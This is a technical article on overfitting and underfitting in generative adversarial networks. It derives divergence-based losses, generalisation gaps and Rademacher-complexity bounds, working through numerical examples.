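# Overfitting and underfitting in generative adversarial networks

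## What a GAN trains and what its loss measures

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning method that produces new examples resembling a given collection, such as photographs of faces. It has two neural networks with opposed aims. The generator turns random numbers into samples. The discriminator learns to score real samples higher than generated ones, and the generator uses those scores to improve. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

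GANs on their own no longer lead image generation. Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative models, treats them as one of two founding families and gives the core of the book to diffusion models, which start from pure noise and remove it step by step. Adversarial training is still used to make these newer systems faster. A diffusion model needs many passes through a large network for each image, so developers train a "student" network to generate images in one pass or a few, a process called distillation. A discriminator compares the student's output with real images or with the slow model's. The survey *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) lists such systems for images, video and the sharpening of low-resolution pictures. *NitroFusion2* (2026) still uses the logarithmic loss from 2014, *ROAD* (2026) applies adversarial training to one-step text-to-image generation at scale, and *High-Fidelity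 Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) calls GAN objectives "widely used in diffusion distillation". Plain GANs are also used in engineering, for example to design structural shells in *Physics-informed, Generative Adversarial Design of Funicular Shells* (2026).

### The two-player game

Real data come from some unknown distribution P_r, for instance the distribution of all the face photographs that someone could have collected. The generator G takes a vector z of random numbers, usually Gaussian, and outputs a sample G(z). Because z is random, G(z) is random too, and its distribution is P_g. Nobody has a formula for P_g; one can only draw from it. The discriminator D takes a sample x and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. Goodfellow and colleagues set the two networks this problem:

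min over G, max over D, of V(D, G) = E_{x∼P_r}[log D(x)] + E_{z∼p(z)}[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E denotes an average over the distribution in its subscript. The first term averages the logarithm of the discriminator's score over real samples. It reaches its maximum of 0 when every real sample scores 1, and it falls sharply when a real sample scores near 0. The second term does the reverse for generated samples, so it is highest when they score near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to increase the sum and the generator's weights to decrease it. Only the second term contains G, so the generator learns about the real data only through the discriminator.

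Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. Each round draws a small batch of noise vectors and a batch of real examples, and moves the discriminator's weights a small step in the direction that raises V. It then draws fresh noise and moves the generator's weights in the direction that lowers V, with the gradient running back through the discriminator into the generator. The procedure allows several discriminator updates for each generator update, but Goodfellow and colleagues used one in the founding GAN paper. They wrote that training the discriminator to completion in each round would take too much computation and "on finite datasets would result in overfitting".

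"Generative Adversarial Nets" also changes the generator's loss in practice. Early in training, the discriminator rejects the generator's crude output with high confidence, so log(1 − D(G(z))) goes flat and the generator gets almost no gradient. Having the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead keeps the same fixed point of the game and gives stronger gradients at the start.

### The best discriminator's score is a divergence

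Hold the generator fixed and suppose that D may be any function whatever. At a given point x, the choice of D(x) affects V only through P_r(x) log D(x) + P_g(x) log(1 − D(x)), where P_r(x) and P_g(x) are the two densities. An expression of the form a log y + b log(1 − y) peaks at y = a/(a + b), so the best discriminator is

D_best(x) = P_r(x) / (P_r(x) + P_g(x)).

Putting this back into V gives

max over D of V(D, G) = −log 4 + 2 · JS(P_r, P_g).

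JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, defined as JS = ½ KL(P_r‖M) + ½ KL(P_g‖M), where M is the equal mixture of P_r and P_g. KL(P‖Q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over samples x from P. JS is 0 if and only if the two distributions are identical, and it reaches its maximum, log 2 (about 0.693), when they do not overlap.

Suppose the data consist of two pictures, a cat and a dog, each appearing half of the time, and the generator produces the cat 80 percent of the time and the dog 20 percent. The best discriminator scores the cat 0.5/1.3, about 0.38, and the dog 0.5/0.7, about 0.71. V is then about −1.285, which exceeds −log 4 (about −1.386) by 0.101. Half of that excess, 0.051, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the generator produces each picture half of the time, both scores become ½ and the excess becomes zero.

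*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) uses two parallel line segments to demonstrate a defect of JS as a training signal. P_r is spread evenly over a vertical segment in the plane, and P_g over an identical segment shifted sideways by θ. For any θ other than 0, the segments do not overlap and JS equals log 2, however large or small the shift. The gradient of JS is then zero, so following it would not move the generator's distribution closer to P_r. Images plausibly behave like this, since they occupy thin surfaces in a very high-dimensional space of pixels, and two thin surfaces hardly ever coincide.

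Their remedy was to minimise another distance, the Wasserstein-1 or earth-mover distance W. Think of P_g as a heap of earth that someone has to reshape into P_r. The cost of a plan is the mass moved times the distance travelled, and W is the cost of the cheapest plan. For the parallel lines W = |θ|, which shrinks smoothly as the lines approach. Searching over all transport plans is intractable, but a theorem, the Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, turns the search into one over functions:

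W(P_r, P_g) = sup over 1-Lipschitz f of E_{x∼P_r}[f(x)] − E_{x∼P_g}[f(x)]

"Sup" means the largest value attainable, or the limit that the values approach. A function f is K-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖ for every pair of points, so a 1-Lipschitz function never changes by more than the distance between its inputs. For the parallel lines, the function that returns the horizontal coordinate (with the right sign) attains |θ|. The formula resembles the GAN objective, except that the discriminator f outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability and there are no logarithms. The Lipschitz limit is necessary because multiplying f by a thousand would otherwise make the gap a thousand times larger.

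Neural networks do not obey such a limit by themselves, and three methods impose it approximately.

- Weight clipping, from the Wasserstein GAN paper, forces every weight back into a small interval (−0.01 to 0.01, say) after each update; Arjovsky and colleagues themselves called it "a clearly terrible way" to do the job.
- The gradient penalty of Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, adds a cost whenever the slope of the discriminator departs from 1 at random points on the lines between real and generated samples.
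- Spectral normalisation, from Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector.

Each method is imprecise. Weight clipping gives a Lipschitz constant that depends on the architecture and isn't set directly, and Gulrajani and colleagues found that it pushed discriminators towards very simple functions. The gradient penalty constrains the discriminator only at the sampled points. Spectral normalisation relies on a quick estimate of each layer's largest singular value, and it limits the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which can be much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant.

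### The distance that practice uses

The Wasserstein formula is one member of a family. Take any class F of allowed discriminators and define

d_F(P_r, P_g) = sup over f in F of E_{x∼P_r}[f(x)] − E_{x∼P_g}[f(x)].

The distance d_F is the largest difference in average score that any discriminator in the allowed set F achieves. Statisticians call it an integral probability metric. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) explains how F determines the distance: all 1-Lipschitz functions give the Wasserstein distance, and all continuous functions with values between 0 and 1 give the total variation distance. In the example of the cat and the dog, the best function with values between 0 and 1 scores the dog 1 and the cat 0, so the total variation distance is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The original 2014 loss is not an integral probability metric because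 it uses logarithms, as *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) points out. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) covers both cases with one definition, which applies a concave function φ to the scores before averaging them. Setting φ(t) = t gives d_F, and φ(t) = log t gives the original loss.

A real discriminator has a fixed architecture, so training can't search over all 1-Lipschitz functions, let alone all functions. It can search only the set F of functions that the architecture can compute as its weights vary. Arora and colleagues call the resulting d_F the neural net distance. A Wasserstein GAN works with this distance rather than W, and the two can differ greatly. If every network in F is 1-Lipschitz, d_F never exceeds W and may be far below it. Enlarging F never lowers d_F.

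Zhang and colleagues proved that a neural net distance of exactly zero forces the two distributions to be equal, even when F contains only single neurons (rectified linear units). If the averages agree for every neuron, they agree for every weighted sum of neurons, and such sums can approximate any continuous function. Training never reaches exactly zero, though, and a small distance guarantees much less. For this single-neuron class, their bound on a standard distance between the distributions grows like d_F to the power 2/(d + 3), where d is the number of dimensions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072, so a neural net distance of 0.01 gives a bound of about 0.997 before constants and logarithmic factors, which rules out almost nothing. Larger networks give a stronger distance, which is one reason to use them.

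### Finite data on one side only

All the averages so far are over the true distributions. In practice, only m real samples are available, so training replaces P_r with the empirical distribution P̂_r, which puts weight 1/m on each sample. An average over P̂_r is the mean over the training set. A finite batch of generated samples likewise gives P̂_g. Training therefore lowers d_F(P̂_r, P̂_g), but the goal is to lower d_F(P_r, P_g). The difference between these two distances is the generalisation gap.

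Limited sample size is a bigger problem for real data than for generated data. More real data may be expensive or impossible to get, whereas generating another sample takes one pass through the generator. Adlam, Weill and Kapoor (2019), in *Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained GANs for 500,000 steps with batches of 64 on 25,000 real images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In that setup, the discriminator processes each real image about 1,280 times, while the generator can supply about 32 million images without repeating one.

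Theorists treat the error from limited real data separately from the error from limited noise draws. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2021), in *An Error Analysis of Generative Adversarial Networks for Learning Distributions*, considered m real samples and N noise draws, and asked how large N must be for the noise sampling to add no significant error. They proved that N of order m^(2 + 2β/d) is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, where β measures the smoothness of the functions that define the distance. The exponent is always above 2, so for 50,000 real images this condition calls for more than 2.5 billion noise draws, ignoring constants. The condition is sufficient, but nothing shows that so many draws are needed in practice. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) also uses separate statistical terms for the data and the noise.

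Drawing more noise samples reduces only the noise term, not the error from having m real samples. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) found that, in practice, adding synthetic samples improved estimates up to a plateau set by the generator's bias and by the uncertainty that comes from its finite training set.

### Overfitting in a classifier, and why GANs differ

In supervised learning, a classifier learns from labelled examples by lowering its average loss on them, the empirical risk. The aim is a low population risk, which is the same loss averaged over the whole distribution. A model overfits when its empirical risk keeps improving while its population risk gets worse. It underfits when it is too weak, or has trained too briefly, to do well even on its training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates the difference between memorizing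 examples and learning a rule with addition modulo a prime. With the prime 7 there are 49 possible sums. A network that has only memorized the 25 sums it saw in training answers those correctly but does no better than chance, one in seven, on the other 24. A network that has learned the rule gets all 49 right. Both have perfect training accuracy, but a held-out test set distinguishes them because the mean loss on fresh examples is an unbiased estimate of the population risk.

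Little of this applies to a GAN without changes. "The model overfits" is ambiguous because a GAN trains two models. The discriminator may fit peculiarities of the training images. The generator may bring its distribution P_g close to the empirical distribution P̂_r but leave it far from the real distribution P_r. Either network may also be too weak for its task, and a failure in one changes the training signal the other receives.

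The objective also changes during training. A classifier's labels are fixed, but half of the discriminator's examples come from a generator that changes at every step, and the generator's loss depends on the current discriminator. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the set-up as a game rather than an optimisation problem because each player's cost depends on parameters that only the other controls. As a result, a loss curve has no fixed meaning. V equals −log 4 when the generator is perfect and the discriminator optimal, but also when the discriminator outputs ½ for every input, however bad the generated images are.

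The last difficulty is measuring the divergence. A classifier's error is an average, so it can be estimated on held-out data, but a divergence is a maximum over discriminators, which can't be read off a test set. For a trained discriminator f, the average score on held-out real images minus the average score on fresh generated ones is a sound estimate of how well f separates P_r from P_g. But some other network in F might separate them better, so, as Adlam and colleagues stress, the estimate is only a lower bound on the neural net distance, even if f does exactly as well on the test set as on the training set. Training a new discriminator on the held-out data overestimates the distance if it finds the maximum over F, because that maximum also reflects chance features of the sample. Even two separate batches from the same distribution will usually show a positive distance.

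## The generalisation gap of a divergence estimate

Suppose the real distribution P_r is uniform on 1,000,000 points and the generator is perfect, so P_g is the same distribution. Every distance between the two is then zero, but an estimate from 1,000 samples of each will differ from zero. The error is typically about 0.02 if the discriminator is one fixed function with values 0 and 1, and about 0.999 if it can be any such function.

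GAN papers discuss errors like these as generalisation, but they use the word for different quantities. Some study the error in a single discriminator's score, and others study the error in the distance itself, which involves a search over discriminators. Others study how much worse a trained generator is than the best one available, or report a trained discriminator's score on fresh samples. One of these quantities can be provably small while another is large.

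All of them build on the difference in average score that one discriminator f achieves between two distributions:

L_f(P, Q) = E_{x∼P}[f(x)] − E_{x∼Q}[f(x)]

The distance d_F(P_r, P_g) is the largest value of L_f(P_r, P_g) over all f in F.

### One discriminator, chosen before the data

For a single f, the gap is the true value minus the value on the samples:

L_f(P_r, P_g) − L_f(P̂_r, P̂_g)

If f is chosen independently of the samples, this gap averages zero over repeated draws, because a sample mean is an unbiased estimate. With m real and n generated samples, its variance is Var(f)/m under P_r plus Var(f)/n under P_g. Scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most ¼, so 1,000 samples on each side give a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/1000 + 0.25/1000), about 0.022. This bound does not depend on the dimension of the data or the size of the network.

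In the million-point example, let f equal 1 on one fixed half of the points and 0 on the other half. The true difference is 0, and the difference between the samples has a standard deviation of exactly this 0.022. The sample difference is as likely to be negative as positive.

The calculation fails for a discriminator that someone has trained on the same samples, since training selects f for its high score there. To cover whichever f training selects, theorists bound the error for every f in the class at once. The result is the uniform gap, which has one part for each side:

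U_r = sup over f in F of |E_{x∼P̂_r}[f(x)] − E_{x∼P_r}[f(x)]|

U_g is the same quantity for the generated samples. If F contains only the half-and-half split, U_r averages about 0.013. If F contains every 0/1 function, U_r is about 0.999, because the function that equals 1 on the sampled points and 0 elsewhere averages 1 on the sample and 0.001 on the true distribution.

### The gap between two distances

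Arora and colleagues put the distance itself into their Definition 1. A generated distribution generalises under a distance d, with error ε, if with high probability

|d(P_r, P_g) − d(P̂_r, P̂_g)| ≤ ε.

The definition of generalisation for a divergence follows the one for classification, where training generalises if training error and test error stay close. The distance between real and generated data must be similar on the training samples and on the full distributions, but neither distance has to be small. A generator that outputs pure static can therefore satisfy the definition if both distances are large and nearly equal.

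The definition allows P̂_g only a polynomial number of samples, because a training algorithm has to finish in polynomial time. These samples must be drawn after the generator is final; otherwise the generator could have adapted its outputs to those particular noise vectors. The real samples cannot be kept separate in this way, since the generator has already learned from P̂_r. Arora and colleagues address this by observing that U_r does not involve the generator. Once U_r is small, it is small for every generator that training produces, and only the generated side needs a fresh sample each time. Their result therefore covers all the generators in a training run, up to a number exponential in the discriminator's parameter count.

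The uniform gap controls the gap between distances by a short argument. For any f in F,

L_f(P̂_r, P̂_g) ≤ L_f(P_r, P_g) + U_r + U_g ≤ d_F(P_r, P_g) + U_r + U_g.

The right-hand side no longer depends on f, so the inequality also holds for the f that makes the left-hand side largest, and d_F(P̂_r, P̂_g) ≤ d_F(P_r, P_g) + U_r + U_g. Exchanging the samples and the true distributions gives the reverse inequality. Together they give

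|d_F(P_r, P_g) − d_F(P̂_r, P̂_g)| ≤ U_r + U_g.

The difference between two suprema is at most the supremum of the differences. *Estimating Certain Integral Probability Metric (IPM) is as Hard as Estimating under the IPM* (2019) uses the same inequality for smoothed versions of the samples. Hasan and Sang (2023), in *Error analysis of generative adversarial network*, prove it for the wider family of losses that apply a function φ to the scores.

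For that family, Arora and colleagues subtract the constant 2φ(1/2) from the distance. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that this makes the distance zero when the discriminator can only output ½. The constant appears in both distances, so it cancels in the gap. With φ = log and no restriction on the discriminator, the formula gives twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, although Arora and colleagues describe the two as the same. This factor of two does not cancel, so the gap computed with the formula is twice the gap in Jensen-Shannon divergence.

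The inequality works in one direction only. Suppose F contains two discriminators, A and B. A scores 0.3 on the true distributions and 0 on the samples, while B scores 0 on the true distributions and 0.3 on the samples. Both distances equal 0.3, so Definition 1 holds with ε = 0, but training selects B, which cannot tell real from generated data. A small gap between distances is therefore weaker evidence than a small uniform gap, which would rule this case out.

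### Why sampling raises the distance

For a generator that does not depend on the samples, the error in the distance has a predictable direction on average:

E[d_F(P̂_r, P̂_g)] = E[sup over f of L_f(P̂_r, P̂_g)] ≥ sup over f of E[L_f(P̂_r, P̂_g)] = d_F(P_r, P_g)

The outer average is over random draws of the samples. The inequality holds because, on every draw, the best discriminator for that draw scores at least as high as any discriminator chosen in advance, including the one that is best for the true distributions. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, since a supremum of linear functions is convex. *Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances* (2022) applies the same step to one of the two samples at a time, and proves that two independent samples from one distribution are, on average, at least as far apart in Wasserstein distance as one sample is from the distribution itself.

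The million-point example shows how the bias grows as the class gets larger. The true distance is 0 in every row, and each side has 1,000 samples.

| Discriminators in F | Average distance between the samples |
|---|---|
| One fixed half-and-half split | 0 (standard deviation 0.022) |
| That split and its reverse | 0.018 |
| 1,000 random splits and their reverses | 0.077 |
| 1,000,000 random splits and their reverses | 0.11 |
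| Every 0/1 function | 0.999 |

With a single function, the estimate has no bias because there is no choice to make. Adding the same function with its 0s and 1s swapped creates bias, because the supremum is then the absolute value of a random error. With a thousand functions, the supremum is the largest of a thousand random errors. With every 0/1 function available, the best one equals 1 on the points that appear only in the real sample and 0 everywhere else. Two samples of 1,000 from a million points share about one point on average, so the estimated distance averages about 0.999. The average falls to 0.05 only with about 127 million samples on each side, or 127 for every point in the set.

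*Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) shows that integral probability metrics have no unbiased estimator. For example, the total variation distance between a fair coin and a coin with probability p of heads is |p − ½|. Any estimate computed from m tosses has an expected value that is a polynomial in p, but |p − ½| is not a polynomial because it has a corner at ½. The squared distance (p − ½)² is a polynomial, and it has an unbiased estimator. Similarly, the square of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance that uses a class of smooth functions defined by a kernel, has an unbiased estimator, which Bińkowski and colleagues use.

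The bias also affects training. Bińkowski and colleagues prove that the generator's gradient is unbiased when the discriminator is fixed. A discriminator learned from samples gives a gradient that is biased relative to the one from the best discriminator for the true distributions.

Jensen's inequality requires a generator that does not depend on the real sample, but a trained generator does. If the perfect generator is replaced with one that outputs the 1,000 training points with equal probability, and every 0/1 function is allowed, the new generator's distance from P̂_r is 0, while its distance from P_r is 0.999. Choosing the discriminator on the data raises the measured distance and choosing the generator on the data lowers it, so the sign of the total error for a trained GAN is not known in advance.

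This memorising generator's distance from P̂_r is zero, but measuring a value close to zero takes many generated samples. With only 1,000 samples, about 37 percent of the training points will be missing, and the measured distance will be about 0.37. With a million samples, it falls to about 0.013.

### The excess error of a trained generator

Someone who wants to know what the finite data cost the final model needs a comparison between generators. Let G be the set of distributions that the generator's architecture can produce. Zhang and colleagues consider a trained distribution P_m that comes within ε of the smallest distance to the training data that any member of G achieves. Its excess error is

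d_F(P_r, P_m) − inf over P in G of d_F(P_r, P),

where "inf" is the smallest value attainable, or the limit that the values approach. It is the true distance of the trained generator minus the true distance of the best generator in G. Zhang and colleagues call it "of more direct interest" than the gap in Definition 1, because it describes the generator that training returns.

The uniform gap on the real data bounds this quantity too. For any P in G,

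d_F(P_r, P_m) ≤ d_F(P̂_r, P_m) + U_r
≤ d_F(P̂_r, P) + ε + U_r
≤ d_F(P_r, P) + 2U_r + ε.

The first step replaces the true data with the sample, which adds at most U_r to the error. The second uses the fact that P_m is nearly the best fit to the sample, which adds at most ε. The third replaces the sample with the true data, which adds at most U_r again. The bound holds for any P in G, including the best one, so the excess error is at most 2U_r + ε.

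The size of G does not appear in this bound because, in the first step, U_r bounds the error from the exchange for every generator in G. The trained generator depends on the data and could be any of them. Zhang and colleagues note that a bound that uses information about G could be sharper.

Suppose F contains every 0/1 function in the million-point example, and G contains both the perfect generator and the memorising one. Training selects the memorising generator because its distance from the sample is 0, while the perfect generator's is 0.999. The memorising generator's excess error is 0.999. The bound 2U_r is about 1.998, which is vacuous because no distance measured with these functions can exceed 1. If F contains only the half-and-half split and its reverse, 2U_r averages about 0.025, and the excess error is small for whatever generator training returns. This includes the memorising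 generator, because this F can hardly distinguish 1,000 points from a million.

A small excess error also does not guarantee a good generator. If the best member of G lies at a distance of 0.4 from the real data, a generator at 0.41 has an excess error of 0.01. Zhang and colleagues split the total distance into a modelling error (the 0.4), a term for the finite sample and the optimisation error ε. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* also keeps the optimisation tolerance separate from the statistical terms. In practice nobody knows ε for a large GAN, because computing it would require finding the best discriminator for each generator and then the best generator, and the losses in both searches have many local optima.

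The bound of Zhang and colleagues assumes that training can average over the whole generated distribution. If training reuses a fixed set of noise vectors, the generator can adapt to them, so U_g for one final generator is not enough and the uniform gap must cover every combination of a discriminator with a generator. Hasan and Sang restate a 2021 result of this kind by Ji, Zhou and Liang, which bounds the excess error by twice U_r plus twice the uniform gap over these combinations. *Statistical Error Bounds for GANs with Nonlinear Objective Functionals* (2024) finds the same dependence on combined networks for losses whose generated-data term is nonlinear in the discriminator, where the simple argument for averages does not apply.

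Other papers define the error differently. Hasan and Sang use the difference between the smallest distance that any generator achieves on the samples and the smallest that any achieves on the true distributions. This difference can be zero even when training selects a poor generator. Suppose generator A has a true distance of 0.1 and a sample distance of 0.5, and B has the reverse. Both minima are 0.1, so the error by this definition is zero, but training selects B, whose excess error is 0.4. The definitions are easy to mix up even within a paper. Hasan and Sang describe Liang's 2017 error as a difference between two minima in their introduction, and as an average excess error in a later section. Tarasov, Mokrov and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Learning Perspective on Semi-dual Adversarial Neural Optimal Transport Solvers*, study a related adversarial method that learns to move one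 distribution onto another at the lowest transport cost. Their generalisation error is the squared distance between the learned map and the ideal map, so it measures error in the network's outputs, not in a divergence.

### The score of a trained discriminator

In practice, an experimenter scores a trained discriminator f̃ on fresh real and generated samples. The average score over fresh draws is L_f̃(P_r, P_g), the lower bound on d_F(P_r, P_g) that Adlam and colleagues stress. Because the bound applies only to the average, a single score can exceed the true distance by chance. With 1,000 fresh samples on each side, the score's standard deviation is up to 0.022.

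How far below the true distance the score falls again depends on the uniform gap. If f̃ came within ε of the best score on its training samples, then

d_F(P_r, P_g) − 2(U_r + U_g) − ε ≤ L_f̃(P_r, P_g) ≤ d_F(P_r, P_g).

The factor of two arises as it does in the excess error, because the bound allows for the uniform gap once in moving from the true distributions to the samples and again in moving back. When the uniform gap is small and training has succeeded, the fresh score is close to the distance. When either condition fails, a low fresh score may mean that the generated data are good or that f̃ is a poor discriminator.

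For a generator that does not depend on the samples, the best score on the training samples is therefore too high on average, and the same discriminator's score on fresh samples is too low. In the million-point example with every 0/1 function, the winning discriminator scores 0.999 on its training samples but about 0 on fresh ones, because only about one fresh sample in a thousand lands on a point that it has memorised. The fresh score equals the true distance in this example only because the true distance is 0. If the real and generated distributions occupied separate halves of a much larger set, the same kind of memorising discriminator would still score near 0 on fresh samples, although the true distance would be 1.

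Comparing these two numbers can make a perfect generator look badly overfitted. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (2020) raises this problem with a 2017 experiment by Danihelka and colleagues, who scored a discriminator on sets it had not been trained on. The estimation procedure then differs between the training set and the others, which makes the bias hard to reason about. The benchmark paper instead estimates the same divergence from scratch for each of the training, validation and test sets. In the million-point example, this gives the perfect generator 0.999 against both the training data and held-out data, so it shows no gap. Given enough generated samples, the memorising generator gets about 0 against the training data and 0.999 against held-out data.

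The remaining upward bias makes the raw scores hard to interpret, so the same paper compares each model's score with that of a model that memorises the training set. In its experiments, a GAN beat this baseline under a divergence computed by a convolutional network. The GAN also beat two models trained by maximum likelihood, though the paper cautions that this may be because the GAN's training objective closely resembles the test.

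### Signs

Adlam and colleagues define the generalisation gap of any metric as its value on the true distribution minus its value on the training set. The sign that indicates overfitting depends on whether the network is trained to raise or lower the metric. A discriminator is trained to raise L_f, so an overfitted one scores higher on the training samples than on the true distributions, and its gap is negative. A generator is trained to lower the distance, so an overfitted one has a positive gap. In the million-point example, with every 0/1 function allowed, the perfect generator has a gap of 0 − 0.999 = −0.999 and the memorising generator has a gap of 0.999 − 0 = +0.999. Definition 1 takes absolute values and gives both the same 0.999, although the first gap arises because the discriminator can use any 0/1 function and the second because the generator copies the training set.

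Papers also differ in which distribution they put first. Bińkowski and colleagues subtract the real average from the generated one, while Zhang and colleagues do the opposite. The order doesn't affect the distance if F contains the reverse of every function in it (−f, or 1 − f for scores between 0 and 1), and most theorems assume this. For a single discriminator, however, reversing the order flips the sign. Adlam and colleagues write L_f with the real data first when they define the Wasserstein distance and with the generated data first when they describe the discriminator's task, and their plots show the negative of the training loss. Excess error doesn't have this ambiguity, because no generator in G can do better than the best one, so it is never negative.

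Estimates also differ in scale. Zhang and colleagues allow scores between −1 and 1 in their total variation example, so the largest possible distance is 2, whereas scores between 0 and 1 give a maximum of 1. A reported gap of 0.5 is a quarter of the maximum on the first scale and half on the second.

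## When Rademacher complexity keeps the gap small

The excess error of a trained generator is at most 2U_r + ε, where U_r is the largest difference between a discriminator's training average and its true average, over all discriminators in F. Nobody can compute U_r because it depends on the unknown distribution P_r. Statisticians instead bound it with the Rademacher complexity of F, which takes a few lines of algebra to work out for some classes.

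### Fitting random signs

Draw m real samples and toss a fair coin for each, writing σ_i = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then look for the function in F whose scores agree best with these meaningless signs. The Rademacher complexity is the average quality of that best match, over both the tosses and the samples:

R_m(F) = E[ sup over f in F of (1/m) Σ σ_i f(x_i) ]

A class that can match any pattern of signs can also match chance patterns in the training set. In the million-point example with 1,000 samples, a class containing only the half-and-half split and its reverse has a complexity of about 0.013. If F contains every 0/1 function, the best match equals 1 on the points with a plus sign and 0 on the rest, so the complexity is the average fraction of plus signs, which is ½.

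The formulas below define Rademacher complexity with 1/m in front of the sum. Zhang and colleagues use 2/m, so their complexity is twice as large and its coefficient in their theorems is half as large. Some definitions use the absolute value of the sum, which makes no difference when F contains −f for every f in F.

### The derivation

If F contains −f or 1 − f for every f in F, the absolute value in U_r is unnecessary, and U_r is the largest value of E_{x∼P_r}[f(x)] − E_{x∼P̂_r}[f(x)] over f in F.

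Imagine a second sample x'_1, ..., x'_m from P_r, called a ghost sample because nobody ever collects it. Its average is an unbiased estimate of the true average. By Jensen's inequality, putting the ghost average in place of the true one inside the supremum can only raise the expected value:

E[U_r] ≤ E[ sup over f of (1/m) Σ (f(x'_i) − f(x_i)) ]

The right-hand side compares two samples from the same distribution. Exchanging x_i with x'_i therefore changes nothing on average, but it reverses the sign of the i-th difference. So we may toss a coin for each pair and exchange the two points on tails, which puts a random sign σ_i in front of each difference. Splitting the supremum into a part for each sample then gives

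E[U_r] ≤ E[ sup over f of (1/m) Σ σ_i (f(x'_i) − f(x_i)) ] ≤ 2R_m(F).

For the class made up of the split and its reverse, 2R_m is 0.025 while U_r averages 0.013, so the factor of 2 is larger than necessary here. But for the class of all 0/1 functions, 2R_m is about 1 and U_r is 0.999, so no smaller factor would work for every class.

This bounds the average of U_r over many possible training sets, but a developer has only one. McDiarmid's inequality covers the difference. If changing any one of m independent inputs moves a quantity by at most c, the quantity exceeds its average by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/(mc²)). When every f takes values between −Δ and Δ, replacing one training image moves U_r by at most 2Δ/m. Setting the probability to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

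U_r ≤ 2R_m(F) + Δ√(2 ln(1/δ)/m).

With 50,000 images, Δ = 1 and 95 percent confidence, the last term is 0.011 for any class whatever. Everything else depends on R_m.

Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues puts this into the bound on the excess error. If P_m is the trained distribution and G the set of distributions that the generator can produce, then with probability at least 1 − δ

d_F(P_r, P_m) − inf over P in G of d_F(P_r, P) ≤ 4R_m(F) + 2Δ√(2 ln(1/δ)/m) + ε.

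They also prove the same bound for a family of losses that includes the logarithmic GAN loss from 2014. The failure probability rises from δ to 2δ because the discriminators for these losses output only negative numbers, so the two directions of error need separate treatment.

The gap between two distances needs a term for each sample. With m real and n generated samples, the same argument gives

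|d_F(P_r, P_g) − d_F(P̂_r, P̂_g)| ≤ 2R_m(F, P_r) + 2R_n(F, P_g) + Δ√(2 ln(1/δ)(1/m + 1/n)),

where the second argument of R names the distribution that supplies the points. This requires bounded scores. A generator fed with Gaussian noise may output arbitrarily large values, and a ReLU network may then give them arbitrarily large scores. Ji and Liang (2018), in *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance*, extended McDiarmid's inequality to such data, provided that the tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Their confidence term grows with the square root of the data's dimension, which is a factor of about 55 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

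### Why reusing the training data does no harm

U_r is a supremum over discriminators alone, so the bound on it still holds when the generator has trained on the real sample.

Corollary 3.1 of Arora and colleagues also applies to K successive generators, each with its own fresh sample. For one generator, the chance that some discriminator's average score on the sample is far from its true average is exponentially small in p, the number of discriminator parameters. The chance that this happens for at least one of the K generators is at most K times as large, which is still small as long as ln K is at most p. For 500,000 training steps, with one generator per step, ln K is 13.1, so 14 discriminator parameters are enough to meet this condition.

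The class F has to be fixed before anyone looks at the data. A developer who tries 20 architectures on the same images and keeps the best one needs the bound to hold for all 20 at once. Setting the failure probability to δ/20 for each architecture ensures this, and at δ = 0.05 it raises the confidence term only by a factor of √2. The complexity term is that of the architecture the developer keeps.

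### Three classes of discriminator

**One ReLU unit.** Suppose every data point x has length at most 1. Write [x; 1] for x with an extra coordinate equal to 1, and let F contain the functions max(v·[x; 1], 0) for all vectors v of length 1. Each function is a network with a single neuron, and its values lie between 0 and √2. To make the class symmetric, Zhang and colleagues also allow weighted sums of these units, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. This adds only the choice of sign, because the best weighted sum puts all its weight on one unit.

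The complexity follows in two moves. The ReLU never stretches differences, and a result called Talagrand's contraction lemma allows us to drop it, leaving the linear functions v·[x; 1]. For those, the best v points along the vector Σ σ_i [x_i; 1], so the supremum is the length of that vector. Its squared length averages at most 2m, because the random signs cancel the cross terms and each [x_i; 1] has squared length at most 2. Hence R_m is at most √2/√m, and the excess error, apart from ε, is at most

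C/√m, with C = 4√2 + 4√ln(1/δ).

At 95 percent confidence, C is 5.66 + 6.92 = 12.58. With m = 50,000, the bound is 12.58/√50,000, or about 0.056. If the generated distribution is known exactly, the gap in the distance is at most half that, 0.028. No distance in this class exceeds 1.41, so the bound is 4 percent of the maximum. The bound falls below 1.41 at about 80 samples and reaches 0.01 at about 1.6 million.

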